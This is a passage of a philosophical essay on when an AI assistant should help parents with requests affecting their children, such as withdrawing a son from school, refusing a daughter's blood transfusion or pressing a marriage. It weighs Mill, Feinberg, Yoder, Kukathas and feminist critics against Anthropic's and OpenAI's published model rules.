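Taylor reaches an earlier limit by rereading Mill. She thinks people confuse his question of which conduct society has any authority over with his separate question of when society is justified in using that authority. Harm to others settles only the first question. Mill's examples of harm include assault and theft, but also refusing to testify for someone and failing to educate one's children, so she takes "harm" to mean bad consequences in general, including fairly mild ones.

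For the second question, Taylor draws on Mill's *Utilitarianism* as well as *On Liberty*. Mill held that a person has a right when someone else has a duty to that particular person, and that others may exact a duty "as one exacts a debt". Some parental duties, such as the duty to love a child, are too general to require any specific act, so they give the child no enforceable claim. But the duty to protect a child's health requires specific acts when the child falls ill. If a parent fails in such a duty and the child is harmed, the state is justified in stepping in, however small the harm.

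Taylor adds the counterexample of laws that forbid parents to hit a child even once. A single smack is not serious harm in Diekema's sense, so if even one such law is justified, serious harm can't be the only ground for interference. Someone who thinks those laws go too far won't accept the example. But the point is fair even though Diekema was writing about refusals of treatment rather than discipline, because he offered the harm principle as the general basis of the state's power to intervene.

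Like Mill, she denies that a parent's liberty extends to decisions made for a child, and she applies this to religious decisions too. So the farmer's sincerity gives him no extra claim.

Early school-leaving fits Taylor's argument better than many medical cases do, because Mill thought parents owe their children schooling. An assistant that accepted her argument would tell the father that his son is entitled to an education and that the planned letter would cut it short. It would decline to write that letter even if the loss looked modest, and offer to help him provide the education another way.

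It is hard to decide what parents owe their children. Mill thought rights came from law or from "tacit understanding". In this case the law allows the boy to leave, the wider society assumes he will stay, and his own community assumes the opposite. The father may say his first duty is to pass on a way of life before his son is too old to learn it. Taylor denies that law or popular opinion determines all of a parent's duties, and says that in doubtful cases we should ask whether interference would promote the general welfare. But people making that judgement will tend to trust the habits they grew up with, which gives minorities little protection.

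### The right to an open future

Diekema took his definition of harm from Feinberg, but Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) sets much stricter limits on parents. It describes rights that a child is too young to use and that adults must save for him until he grows up, such as the right to choose an occupation. Feinberg called these rights-in-trust and argued that someone can violate them before the child can use them. A baby can't walk yet, but a person who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to walk down the street as an adult. Feinberg applied the idea to religious upbringing, including *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 American case about Amish children leaving school.

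On this view, an option closed in childhood is a loss even if the adult never misses it. At thirty the boy may be a farmer who is glad he left school, but Feinberg could still say that the father wronged his son at fourteen by making a choice that was the son's to make. Diekema's imminence condition handles such losses badly. Options usually close slowly, and each missed year of school looks recoverable at the time, so the harm may never count as imminent.

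Nobody could respect this right if it were taken literally, though, because every upbringing closes some options. If the boy stays at school until eighteen, he will know less about the land, and he may never be as much at home in his community's customs as boys who left earlier. A child with a secular upbringing can convert later, but he can't grow up devout. Trying to keep as many options open as possible would also favour a broad and rather shallow childhood, which many traditional parents reject. A modest version is more convincing. It requires parents to leave a child able to take up another life, which in practice means literacy, some knowledge of the outside world and perhaps a basic qualification.

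An assistant that accepted the modest version would care most about whether the decision can be undone. It would readily write a letter asking for a year's leave that held the boy's place and left him able to take his exams. It would hesitate to write one withdrawing him permanently, and would at least tell the father what his son could not easily get back. Under the harm threshold there is no difference between the two letters, because neither puts the boy in danger.

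### Advising parents and overruling them

These views could justify constant interference. Diekema's point about college and the morning coffee applies here too, and Wilkinson (2019), in *In defense of a conditional harm threshold test for paediatric decision-making*, adds food, choice of school and screen time as areas where parents constantly fall short of what is best. An assistant that resisted every shortfall would be unbearable. It would probably also treat traditional families worst, because unfamiliar customs are easier to notice than familiar bad habits.

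Taylor answers that a breach of duty justifies interference but doesn't require it, and that the state may have good reasons to hold back. She also counts education, counselling and support for parents as forms of intervention, so the response need not be harsh. English courts rule only when someone brings them a dispute, so they don't seek out imperfect families either. The Court of Appeal noted in the Gard case that very many families and hospitals reach agreement without a judge.

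A better reply is that advising parents and overruling them need different standards. Diekema treats the child's best interests as the aim and harm as the limit, and Wilkinson and Saunders also separate the ideal that guides parents from the point at which outsiders may overrule them. Someone could accept Diekema's threshold for courts and still think anyone advising a parent should aim for the child's best interests.

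Since an assistant mostly advises, the more demanding views can influence much of what it does. Declining to write the letter is harder to classify, because it is more than advice but doesn't overrule the father or stop anyone else from helping him. Wilkinson makes a related distinction for doctors, and would apply the harm threshold only when a court is asked to stop parents from getting treatment that other professionals are willing to provide. The Gard litigation raised a similar issue, because the parents argued that the hospital had no power to seek an order against a therapy it did not intend to give. UK Human Rights Blog's *Alternative treatment for seriously ill child not in his best interests* (2017) suggested that jurisdiction was perhaps the most interesting question in the case.

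Advice can still go too far. Wilkinson stresses that reasonable people often disagree about what is best for a child, and in those cases an adviser has no single right answer to press. It seems enough for the assistant to ask once what the boy wants and what he will go on learning, mention the exams he would miss and the question of whether the school would take him back, and then write the letter. It would have reason to hold back from writing it if the father said that his son's lessons would stop, or that he didn't want the boy to know about the letter until the school had removed him from its roll.

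## The case for wider toleration of families and communities

Three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, kept their fourteen- and fifteen-year-old children out of high school to prepare them for life in a farming community, although state law required attendance until sixteen. A county court fined each father $5. Wisconsin's supreme court reversed the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The case is probably the best-known legal victory for the idea that outsiders should rarely impose their own views about what harms a child.

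### What the Amish parents won

The fathers belonged to Amish churches, which try to live apart from the modern world. They accepted eight grades of school because their children needed to read the Bible, run a farm and deal with outsiders. They objected to high school because it taught competition and worldly success, and because it took children away from the community in the years before adult baptism. They believed sending their children there would endanger the whole family's salvation. Wisconsin conceded that they were sincere.

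Chief Justice Warren Burger held that only an interest "of the highest order" could outweigh a claim to religious freedom, and then examined what two more years of school would achieve. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory high school could do Amish children great psychological harm and would eventually destroy the community. Donald Erickson, an education expert, called the Amish system of learning by doing "ideal" for the life it prepared children for. Amish eighth-graders did about as well as other children in basic skills. No Amish person in the county was known to have committed a crime, taken public assistance or been out of work. The state didn't contradict any of this testimony.

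Wisconsin argued that some children would leave the Amish and be badly equipped for life outside. Burger called this speculative, saying there was no specific evidence that members left or that those who did became a burden. This is the weakest part of his opinion. Justice Byron White, who voted with him, said the record did contain evidence that many young people leave. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, cited a loss of 30% in one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50% elsewhere. The Court had good evidence about Amish people who stay but very little about those who leave.

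The victory was also narrow, covering one or two years of school. Burger thought few other groups could prove as much as the Amish, who had three centuries of history behind them. He added that someone who rejected modern life for philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no such right. This distinction is hard to reconcile with Diekema's rule that a parent's reasons shouldn't affect the outcome, and no constitutional text obliges an assistant to follow Burger here. Burger also kept an exception for decisions that "jeopardize the health or safety of the child" or might place significant burdens on society. He distinguished *Prince v. Massachusetts* partly on this ground, so *Yoder* gives no real support to parents who refuse blood transfusions for a child.

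Douglas objected that the Court had treated the dispute as one between parents and the state. He thought a child mature enough to disagree should be heard, since "the future of the student" was at stake. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified. When asked, she said her religion was the only reason she wasn't in school, and Douglas accepted the exemption in her case alone. Burger answered that nobody had accused the parents of keeping their children home against their wishes, which was true, although nobody had asked the other two children. *Denying Education to Children* (Cohen-Almagor, 2021) criticises the decision out of a similar concern about the community's power over its own members.

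Before the trial, the fathers' lawyer suggested a plan used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and kept a journal of their work at home. The state superintendent refused because the plan was not "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling. An assistant could offer to draft a similar proposal for the farmer. This would give his son more than a withdrawal letter does and still respect what the farmer is trying to pass on.

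### Kukathas on toleration and conscience

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would tolerate far more than the Court did. In *O arquipélago liberal*, Kukathas (1998) describes a good society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration, with no central authority deciding how they should live. He argues that no authority has perfect access to the truth when people disagree about right and wrong, and that nobody should have to act against conscience. Toleration in his sense demands very little, since a person can tolerate a community while despising everything it stands for.

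Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts Chandran Kukathas's view of toleration with Will Kymlicka's. Kymlicka values toleration because it serves individual autonomy, so he can stop tolerating a group that denies girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as a first principle, so a failure to promote autonomy doesn't justify intervention. Levey (2004), in *The Liberal Archipelago*, points out that Kukathas rejects cultural rights but gives communities great authority to live as they please. That authority depends on individuals being free to join and leave.

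In *Cultural Toleration* (1997), Kukathas accepted that some of the communities he would tolerate might deny their children conventional medicine. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) quotes a later passage in which he admits that his liberal order leaves children "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he thinks it would be worse for somebody to decide what is right for people with very different moral standards, and he thinks liberals should be reluctant to give a state that job.

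History offers some support for wider toleration. Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, recalls that Australians once thought indigenous peoples should be allowed to die out and migrants should be assimilated. Australian officials also took many Aboriginal children from their families, often in the name of the children's welfare, and were confident that they knew what harmed a child.

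Toleration of this kind doesn't require relativism, the view that values have no authority outside the culture that produced them. Freeman (2019), in *Culture Childhood and Rights*, understands why relativism attracts people who oppose imperialism, but rejects it. Someone could likewise reject relativism, believe that a custom is plainly wrong, and still distrust everyone who offers to suppress it.

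But distrust of the state is a weak reason to let a particular child die when a doctor could easily save her. Norton, who is sympathetic to much of *The Liberal Archipelago*, would still intervene when a group refuses children medical care. Kukathas's own premises also leave some room for intervention. He says an authority is legitimate only if those subject to it acquiesce, and a newborn can't acquiesce. In his 1998 essay, he also treats effects on third parties, who might include a believer's child, as a further question. He denies there that outsiders must tolerate every accepted authority whatever the consequences.

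He uses "toleration" to mean only leaving people alone, so his argument is a much stronger objection to reporting the Witness mother to the authorities than to declining to write her letter.

### Galston's limits

William Galston, an American political theorist, also argues for broad toleration, but from value pluralism. This view, usually associated with Isaiah Berlin, holds that there are many genuine goods, that they conflict, and that no single ranking of them is right for everyone. A life of obedience in a close community and a life spent questioning everything may both be good. The state therefore should not push everyone towards the second, and Galston holds that liberalism is about protecting diversity rather than valuing choice.

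Galston sets firmer limits than Kukathas, however. He would let the state protect human life and the normal development of children's basic capacities, and make sure people can function in the wider society. He also wants members to have a real chance of leaving. They need to know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free of anything like brainwashing, and be fit to live somewhere else. Value pluralism allows for these limits because it doesn't treat every outcome as a matter of taste, and people who rank goods very differently can still agree that starvation is bad.

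Galston's limits would protect the six-year-old who needs blood. It is less clear whether they would protect the farmer's son, who can read and knows something of the outside world but may be fit for little work besides farming. The conditions for leaving can also expand until they require most of the schooling that traditional parents object to. Still, an assistant could use Galston's list more easily than Kukathas's archipelago, because the list separates a few things worth resisting from many customs that are merely unfamiliar.

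### When parents think the treatment is the greater harm

Galston's list rests on the assumption that a child's early death is among the worst things that can happen to her. A Witness mother may disagree, however much she loves her daughter. Suppose she believes that God forbids taking in blood and that a person who disobeys can lose eternal life. Accepting the transfusion would then risk eternal life to protect some decades of earthly life. By Feinberg's maxim that a graver harm justifies precautions at a lower probability, the mother should refuse even if she has serious doubts about the doctrine.

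Brummett (2019) argues in *Whose harm?* that the harm principle can't settle this dispute. Anyone can recognise a severe burn or a broken bone as a harm, but some harms exist only if a particular view of reality is true. For example, eating pork is a serious matter to some Muslims but ordinary to many other people. Both sides in a dispute over a blood transfusion say they are preventing harm to the child, so appealing to harm alone can't settle which side is right.

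Brummett tests this by imagining Diekema as a hospital ethicist in a society where 95% of people are Jehovah's Witnesses and a parent asks for a blood transfusion for her child. Most people there would say that the request puts the child at serious and imminent risk, that the state should intervene in all similar cases, and that most parents would agree. The conditions that justify forcing a transfusion in Seattle would then justify forbidding one in that society.

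Diekema could reply that he names death and loss of health as serious harms, so officials who ignored them would be misusing his conditions. But people would still disagree about which harms belong on his list. Anyone who ranks a child's death above the loss of her salvation takes a side in that disagreement, and Brummett is right that doctors and judges do this whenever they order a transfusion.

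He also reports a case that shows how much such an order can hurt a believer. In 2009 a seventeen-year-old in Pennsylvania had severe anaemia, and she and her parents refused blood. A doctor got a court order, and the transfusion saved her life. Four years later she told medical students that she had lost eternal paradise and would "rather have died pure". Several students said they wouldn't give a transfusion in a similar case. Her distress was real whether or not her belief was true, and a doctor who overrules a patient should take it into account. But she lived to object only because the doctor overruled her, and because she had a settled faith of her own at seventeen, her case is weak evidence about a six-year-old.

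Brummett thinks doctors and courts must either stay neutral about religious claims and let some children die, or admit that they reject certain claims and say which. He prefers the second option and proposes "middle-level" metaphysical claims, which fall short of a complete worldview but limit which beliefs may guide a child's treatment. Examples include the claims that exorcism doesn't cure autism, that prayer alone isn't the best remedy for sickness, and that blood transfusions don't bar anyone from salvation. He insists that denying a religious claim is as metaphysical as asserting it.

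These examples differ in whether the claims can be tested. Researchers can check whether autistic children improve after an exorcism, but not how a transfusion affects a soul. Brummett admits that he offers no method for choosing which claims belong on the list. Without one, people will tend to include whatever denials they need to reach the verdicts they already favour. A judge who declared God's view of blood would not persuade Witness parents and would worry believers of other faiths.

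A more modest standard seems to give the same result. Under it, no guardian may risk a child's life on a claim that nobody can check and that the child is too young to assess. A judge can apply this standard without calling the mother's belief false. It also works better in Brummett's imaginary society, where it would stop Witness officials from withholding blood from a secular family's child.

Brummett could fairly answer that this standard still favours the present life over the next. But a court that gave untestable eternal losses the weight believers give them could never protect a child from a sincere parent, because no medical fact could outweigh an eternal loss. Under this standard, an assistant can explain the mother's belief accurately, tell her that it can't judge questions of salvation, and still decline to help her forbid a blood transfusion for a dying child.

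### Okin and Barry on the weakest members

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought that tolerating groups too often meant tolerating the men who run them. As Kukathas reports in his 2001 lecture, she argued that many minorities claiming group rights are more patriarchal than the society around them, and that women in such a group might be better off if its culture died out or, preferably, changed from within. Kukathas agrees that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but he would put multiculturalism first and says Okin doesn't explain well enough why feminism should take precedence.

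Okin's best argument concerns women's ability to leave their communities. Cannold's *Multiculturalism and Feminism* describes her demand for "realistic rights of exit", under which the state may tolerate discrimination against a woman only if she is actually able to build a life elsewhere. A girl who leaves school early and marries young may be the least able to go, even though she has the most reason to. According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas grants that leaving can require great sacrifices but maintains that people who face them are still free.

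Baccarini and Perhat answer Kukathas with an imaginary woman called Meliha. She hates her life in a closed community but doesn't know that any other life is possible. Even if she found out, she would lack the skills to survive outside. Nobody forces her to stay, yet she lives by other people's consciences. Kukathas believes freedom of conscience matters most, so he has good reason to care whether Meliha can use hers. This objection is stronger than an appeal to autonomy because it starts from his own principle.

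In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political philosopher Brian Barry argued that groups should be free to run their affairs almost as they like, provided that their members are adults of sound mind who take part voluntarily. Children meet neither condition, so this freedom doesn't cover how a community treats them.

Barry also denied that harm is just a local idea. Baccarini and Perhat quote his remark that what people have inflicted on each other out of revenge or hatred, including pain, imprisonment, hunger and mutilation, is "monotonously similar" throughout history. People choose these things because victims everywhere find them bad. Barry also discusses critics who regretted the end of smallpox in India because the goddess Sittala Devi, who protected people from it, had lost her purpose. He saw nothing especially Western in preferring health to sickness. His argument works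 well against someone who thinks harm is only a convention, but not against the Witness mother, who agrees that death is bad and thinks something else is worse.

Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, accepts Okin's judgement of forced marriage and similar practices but says she concentrates on extreme cases and ignores how hard it is to judge other cultures. He mentions societies where adult women, including academics, freely undergo clitoridectomy after their last child. That example may trouble an outsider who wants to ban the practice for everyone, but it does not support performing it on a girl.

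People can also worry too much about judging other cultures. *Multiculturalism without Culture* arose partly from a concern that fear of cultural imperialism was paralysing feminism, and it takes up Okin's advice to ask who benefits from claims made on a culture's behalf. An assistant could use that advice when the father says tradition requires his 17-year-old daughter to marry the man her family has chosen, because he is speaking for the tradition but she would have to live with the husband.

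### One assistant and millions of families

Toleration matters more for an assistant than for a doctor because an assistant can advise far more families. *The End of Tolerance* (2000) describes a Mexican mother in Houston who finds it natural to leave her three-year-old at home with an older child who isn't yet a teenager. A paediatrician who considered this neglect would affect the families in one practice, and the mother could find another doctor. A popular assistant with the same view would repeat it to every such mother, including those in places where nearly everyone leaves children this way. If it had a million conversations a year about family customs and wrongly objected in 1% of them, ten thousand families would hear the objection. Those mistakes would probably fall on the same few customs, whereas the mistakes of thousands of doctors would partly cancel out. Tests of how models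 treat different religions can show whether such mistakes affect some faiths more than others.

In *Yoder*, Burger quoted an earlier ruling that the state has no general power "to standardize its children" by forcing them all into public schools. A parent who dislikes an assistant's answer can try a competitor, but one trained on much the same text may give much the same answer. Kukathas's archipelago depends on many authorities that disagree. If families everywhere consult two or three assistants that apply similar standards of harm, some of that disagreement could disappear even if no one intends it.

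Scale also multiplies the mistakes of an assistant that is too willing to help. If it agreed to write every letter refusing a child a blood transfusion, it would repeat that error across many hospitals, and a child could die each time. The argument from scale is therefore a reason to avoid repeated errors, which isn't quite the same as a reason to tolerate more. It supports resisting a short list of harms that people in almost every culture recognise, such as death, serious injury and captivity, and leaving more to the family when the harm is disputed. With the mother in Houston, the assistant could ask how old the older child is and whether an adult is within reach, tell her what local law says, and leave the decision to her unless her answers suggested real danger.

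## Judging an assistant by its own contribution to the harm

Since an assistant can't overrule anyone, a test meant for judges or doctors may not suit it. Another approach is to ask how much the assistant's help would add to the harm. The assistant could then help with some requests related to terrible outcomes if its contribution would be slight, and decline some that threaten milder ones if it would be the main contributor.

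The underlying idea is complicity, moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Complicity therefore requires a wrong. On Feinberg's account, a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood for herself wrongs nobody, so an assistant that helps her isn't complicit in anything. Whether she wrongs her six-year-old daughter by refusing blood on the girl's behalf is a question for the harm threshold and its rivals, because a theory of complicity can't answer it.

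### What makes a helper complicit

A helper's share in a harm depends largely on what the helper knew. A shopkeeper who sells rope has no share in what a customer does with it, unless the customer mentioned his plan or made it obvious. An assistant that writes the Witness mother's letter to the surgeons knows its purpose, because the purpose is in the letter. The father who wants his 17-year-old daughter to accept a husband says only that he wants her to agree. The assistant doesn't know what will happen if she refuses, but it can ask. If it doesn't ask because it would rather not know, its ignorance does little to excuse it.

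How much the assistant's help contributes to the harm also matters. The hospital letter risks the gravest of the three harms, but more people could prevent that harm, because the letter goes to people who can examine the child and ask a judge to overrule her mother. The letter claiming a religious exemption from measles vaccination goes to a school that may have little power to refuse it, so it can take effect almost as soon as it arrives. The father's letter goes straight to his daughter.

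The mother can write her own letter or copy one, so an assistant's refusal may change nothing for her daughter. The availability of other help matters a great deal to the outcome, but it is a weak excuse for taking part. A man who holds the ladder for a burglar can't defend himself by saying that someone else would have held it. Availability is also easy to overstate. A parent could find a standard exemption letter in minutes, but the father probably couldn't find a persuasive letter built around everything he knows about his daughter.

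A helper may also endorse the act. Catholic moral theologians distinguish formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, from material cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing it. They consider formal cooperation always wrong and material cooperation sometimes permissible. It is doubtful whether an assistant has purposes in this sense, but its words can endorse an act. If it tells the father that he is right to insist, it has taken his side even if it never writes the letter. An assistant can also accommodate a belief without endorsing it. For example, drafting the mother's letter in her own voice doesn't commit the assistant to her view of blood.

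One objection is that a helper who cares only about complicity can always avoid it by doing nothing. If the assistant turns the mother away, it hasn't contributed to the harm, but her daughter is just as likely to die. Someone who accepts this approach therefore also needs to care about what happens to the child, and developers do try to account for the harm of not helping in the rules they publish.

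### Anthropic's list of considerations

*Claude's Constitution*, the current rules that Anthropic published for its assistant Claude in January 2026, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate "safety codes that protect others". The comparison suits the contribution view quite well, because a contractor won't pour an unsafe foundation himself but doesn't inspect other people's houses. However, a contractor can look up the code, while most family practices have no such code and the law often permits what worries people. Claude therefore has to work out much of the code as it goes.

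Anthropic lists eight considerations that affect how much weight a potential harm should get. Applied to the mother's letter forbidding blood for her daughter, they come out roughly like this:

- **Probability:** modest, since the surgeons may never need blood and may overrule the letter if they do.
- **Counterfactual impact:** small, if she could write much the same thing herself.
- **Severity and reversibility:** as bad as possible, because the child could die.
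- **Breadth:** one child.
- **Proximate cause:** Claude isn't it, because the mother and the surgeons act in between.
- **Consent:** the mother has given hers, and her daughter can't.
- **Responsibility:** less if the mother misled Claude about the facts.
- **Vulnerability:** very high for a six-year-old who needs surgery.

The list covers most of what makes a helper complicit, but it has no numbers or ranking, so two careful people could apply it to this letter and disagree. Anthropic adds that causing harm directly is generally worse than making it easier for someone else to cause. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class that a burglar attends, though both may have done wrong. Unrequested help also has to meet a higher standard than requested help. If Claude suggested unprompted that the mother forbid blood, it would be more to blame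 than if it typed out her decision.

The constitution tells Claude to respect people's right to make choices "within their own purview", even when they may harm themselves. A Jehovah's Witness's advance refusal of blood for herself fits this easily. The text refers to people harming "themselves or their interests", and its examples are a legal but very dangerous activity and a risky personal venture, so the natural reading does not cover serious harm to a child. A parent might still say that her child's medical care is within her purview, and legally much of it is. The text gives little help with milder matters such as a child's diet or schooling.

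Claude may also answer questions within a system of belief without endorsing it. For example, Anthropic says Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. By the same reasoning, Claude could explain how Jehovah's Witnesses read the biblical passages on blood. Anthropic asks for more care with alternative medicine, because answers about it can do harm even when they are honest. It is harmless to tell a curious adult what a herb is supposed to do in a healing tradition, but if the person asking is a father whose baby has a high fever, Claude should advise him to see a doctor.

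If Claude helps with only part of a request, it must say so. Anthropic considers it a failure to give someone a watered-down version of a task without telling them why, and wants Claude to be a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines. So if Claude writes the mother's request for blood-saving techniques but leaves out the sentence that forbids transfusion even to save her daughter's life, it should tell her that it left the sentence out. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, though here they would be useful to her. Anthropic also considers it a failure to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

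The constitution lists seven hard constraints, things Claude must never do, and none of them covers any of the three cases. The constraints deal with matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on power grids and sexual abuse material involving children. The constitution leaves family and religious practice almost entirely to Claude's judgement.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

The Model Spec is the set of rules that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes for its models and often revises. The October 2025 edition gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users. At the bottom are guidelines that context alone can set aside. The model should do what users and developers ask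 unless the request falls into a specific category that requires refusal or "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as is safe.

The root rules mostly prohibit behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, cause "direct physical harm to people" or break the law. OpenAI also drew red lines around severe harms. Its examples include torture, human trafficking, forced labour and child abuse, but not forced marriage or refusing a child medical care, although the wording leaves room for harms it doesn't name. The surgeons decide what to do with the hospital letter, so it doesn't harm the child directly and the rule about physical harm may not apply.

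If two root rules conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction, while Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Inaction makes more sense when an agent is about to delete somebody's files than when a frightened parent needs facts about her child's operation. OpenAI partly addresses this with a separate commitment to give ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but it only encourages outside developers to do the same. A church that built its own app on the model might not feel obliged to mention what happens to a child who loses too much blood. Under Anthropic's firmer rule, Claude should by default give basic safety information or point to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business behind the app wants.

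The newest edition, of 29 October 2026, relies somewhat more on judgement. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI now organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means both keeping to firm boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, which presumably covers the child in the hospital and the daughter who receives her father's letter.

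Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists two added principles that could conflict here. One is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act, and the other is to follow relevant social norms. A father who chooses his daughter's husband may be following his community's norms and breaking those of the surrounding country. If "relevant" means the community's norms, the second principle supports him. The first supports his daughter, but it may not apply to her because she isn't the user.

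The change may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so a model can't learn from them how to handle difficult cases. That is a drawback for requests like these three, where each side has a reasonable argument.

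*One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" on 14 September 2026, and that it shares some basic norms with Anthropic's constitution, such as not deceiving users and not facilitating crimes. The norm against facilitating crimes rules out helping a father who plans to lock his daughter in the house, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should help with the exemption letter, which the law expressly allows.

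Companies write all these documents, and the families who live with the results have no vote on them. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who was among more than a dozen outside reviewers of Claude's constitution, pointed out that Anthropic doesn't claim the document comes from the people it governs. Anthropic also consulted others, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to the Harvard Gazette. Such consultation can catch mistakes, but a parent whom Claude refuses to help has nothing like the appeals that the Amish fathers had in Wisconsin.

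The documents also describe aims rather than results. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs may not always match its ideals, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission about OpenAI's models.

### Where weighing and rules disagree

Both companies mix two methods, weighing considerations and checking whether a request falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic has hard constraints, and OpenAI asks for judgement about consequences. It is still useful to compare an assistant that only weighs with one that only checks, because they would treat the three cases differently.

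With the hospital letter, the weighing assistant would see that the harm is as severe and irreversible as any, but that the letter contributes fairly little to it. Most of that contribution comes from the sentence forbidding blood even if the child is dying, while most of the benefit comes from the rest, so the assistant would write the letter without that sentence. The rule-following assistant would ask whether a parent may lawfully write such a letter, which she generally may, and whether the request counts as child abuse or physical harm. It would write the whole letter if the request doesn't count, and otherwise refuse or look for a safe partial answer. Its response therefore depends heavily on how someone has defined child abuse and physical harm.

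The exemption letter is lawful by definition, so the rule-following assistant writes it. Under Anthropic's rules, it is among the requests that call for care because they are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". The weighing assistant might write it too, but would probably add what the child and the child's classmates stand to lose. The two assistants would differ more if the legislature abolished religious exemptions. The rule-following assistant would stop helping when the new law took effect. The weighing assistant would take the new law into account, since respect for the law is one of the things it weighs, but the risk of measles would be the same.

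Both assistants would refuse to write a letter telling the daughter that she will lose her home if she doesn't marry. Suppose instead that the father wants to write that her grandmother is dying and has only this one wish. The claim may be true, and the letter is certainly lawful. The weighing assistant would consider that a marriage is hard to undo, that the daughter is 17 and depends on her father, and that such a letter could make her consent less free. It would also consider whether she can say no. A rule-following assistant might treat it as an ordinary family letter. But one of OpenAI's 2025 red lines rules out using its models for "targeted" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The passage also mentions civic processes, so OpenAI was perhaps thinking of political campaigns, but the wording could also cover a father and his daughter. Rules need interpreting too, and whoever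 interprets them ends up weighing some of the same things.

Anthropic's updated usage policy, which governs what customers may do with Claude, also flatly prohibits tracking people without their consent. Yeniçağ's *Anthropic’ten radikal adım* reports that the ban covers both live monitoring and the analysis of past data. If the father wanted help tracking his daughter's phone to find out whom she meets, this rule would be a better guide than a list of considerations, because it leaves him less to argue with. But it may be unclear how the rule applies to a minor, for whom a parent can often consent.

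Anthropic grants in its constitution that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but says it mostly prefers judgement because rules often fail to anticipate situations. Predictability matters more for religious families than this preference suggests. An assistant that judges each case afresh may hesitate when a parent quotes scripture, and a rule makes it easier to treat similar cases alike, as Diekema demands.

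### A parent is neither a stranger nor the patient

Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness and on avoiding harm distinguishes users, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people, whose interests it should consider. For example, if Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. This works for two adults haggling over a car, but a parent who writes about a child doesn't fit, because the parent also has authority over the child and a duty to look after her. Neither this guidance nor OpenAI's red lines and levels of authority in the 2025 edition deal with a parent deciding for a child.

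Consent shows most clearly why judging an assistant by its own contribution to a harm doesn't replace paediatric ethics, since the assistant still needs a view of how far parents may speak for their children. The constitution treats consent as a reason to give a harm less weight, but its only example is a user who wants information that could harm nobody else. A mother's consent can't stand in for her daughter's when the girl's life is at risk. But if a parent's consent counted for nothing, an assistant would have to treat a mother who wants her daughter's ears pierced like a stranger who wants to pierce them. A parent's consent should count for a lot when the possible harm is minor, and for less as the harm becomes more serious. This is close to Diekema's threshold, except that the weight given to parents falls gradually instead of at a single point.

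The consideration of vulnerability has a similar gap. Anthropic refers to the vulnerability of "those involved", which can include a child, but its example is vulnerable people who may be using Claude. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes a revision of 18 August 2026 that clarified how the company's assistants should relate to teenagers. This would matter if the 17-year-old typed a message herself, but it helps her less when her father is typing.

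According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Anthropic's usage policy also requires companies that build on Claude to ensure that a qualified human can review its recommendations when they affect a person's health, and that this person knows AI was involved. If that person is six years old, the parent who asked for the recommendation will normally receive this information for her.

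### A thousand parents with the same request

An assistant can't tell which kind of parent it is talking to, and many people send it the same words. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, since its decisions work more like policies than individual choices. Anthropic gives the example of a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe, and the answer is easy to find, so Claude can give it. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use its help to harm others, while other tasks could do so little damage that Claude can carry them out even if most senders mean harm.

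The exercise has no arithmetic in it, but a rough calculation with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose 1,000 Jehovah's Witness parents ask the assistant for a letter telling surgeons to operate on their child without blood, even if the child is dying. A clear letter is worth one unit to each family because it gets them a proper discussion and a better plan. In 40 of the operations, the child will bleed badly enough to need a transfusion. Without the assistant's help, each of those children has a 1% chance of dying or suffering lasting injury because the surgeons hesitate. The assistant's more forceful letter raises that chance to 1.5%.

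The harm the assistant adds is the number of children in danger multiplied by the increase in risk, or 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 deaths or lasting injuries per thousand letters. Suppose each death or lasting injury counts as 10,000 units. The assistant could instead leave out the sentence about a dying child and tell the parents it has done so. Suppose this letter is worth 0.8 units to each family and adds no risk.

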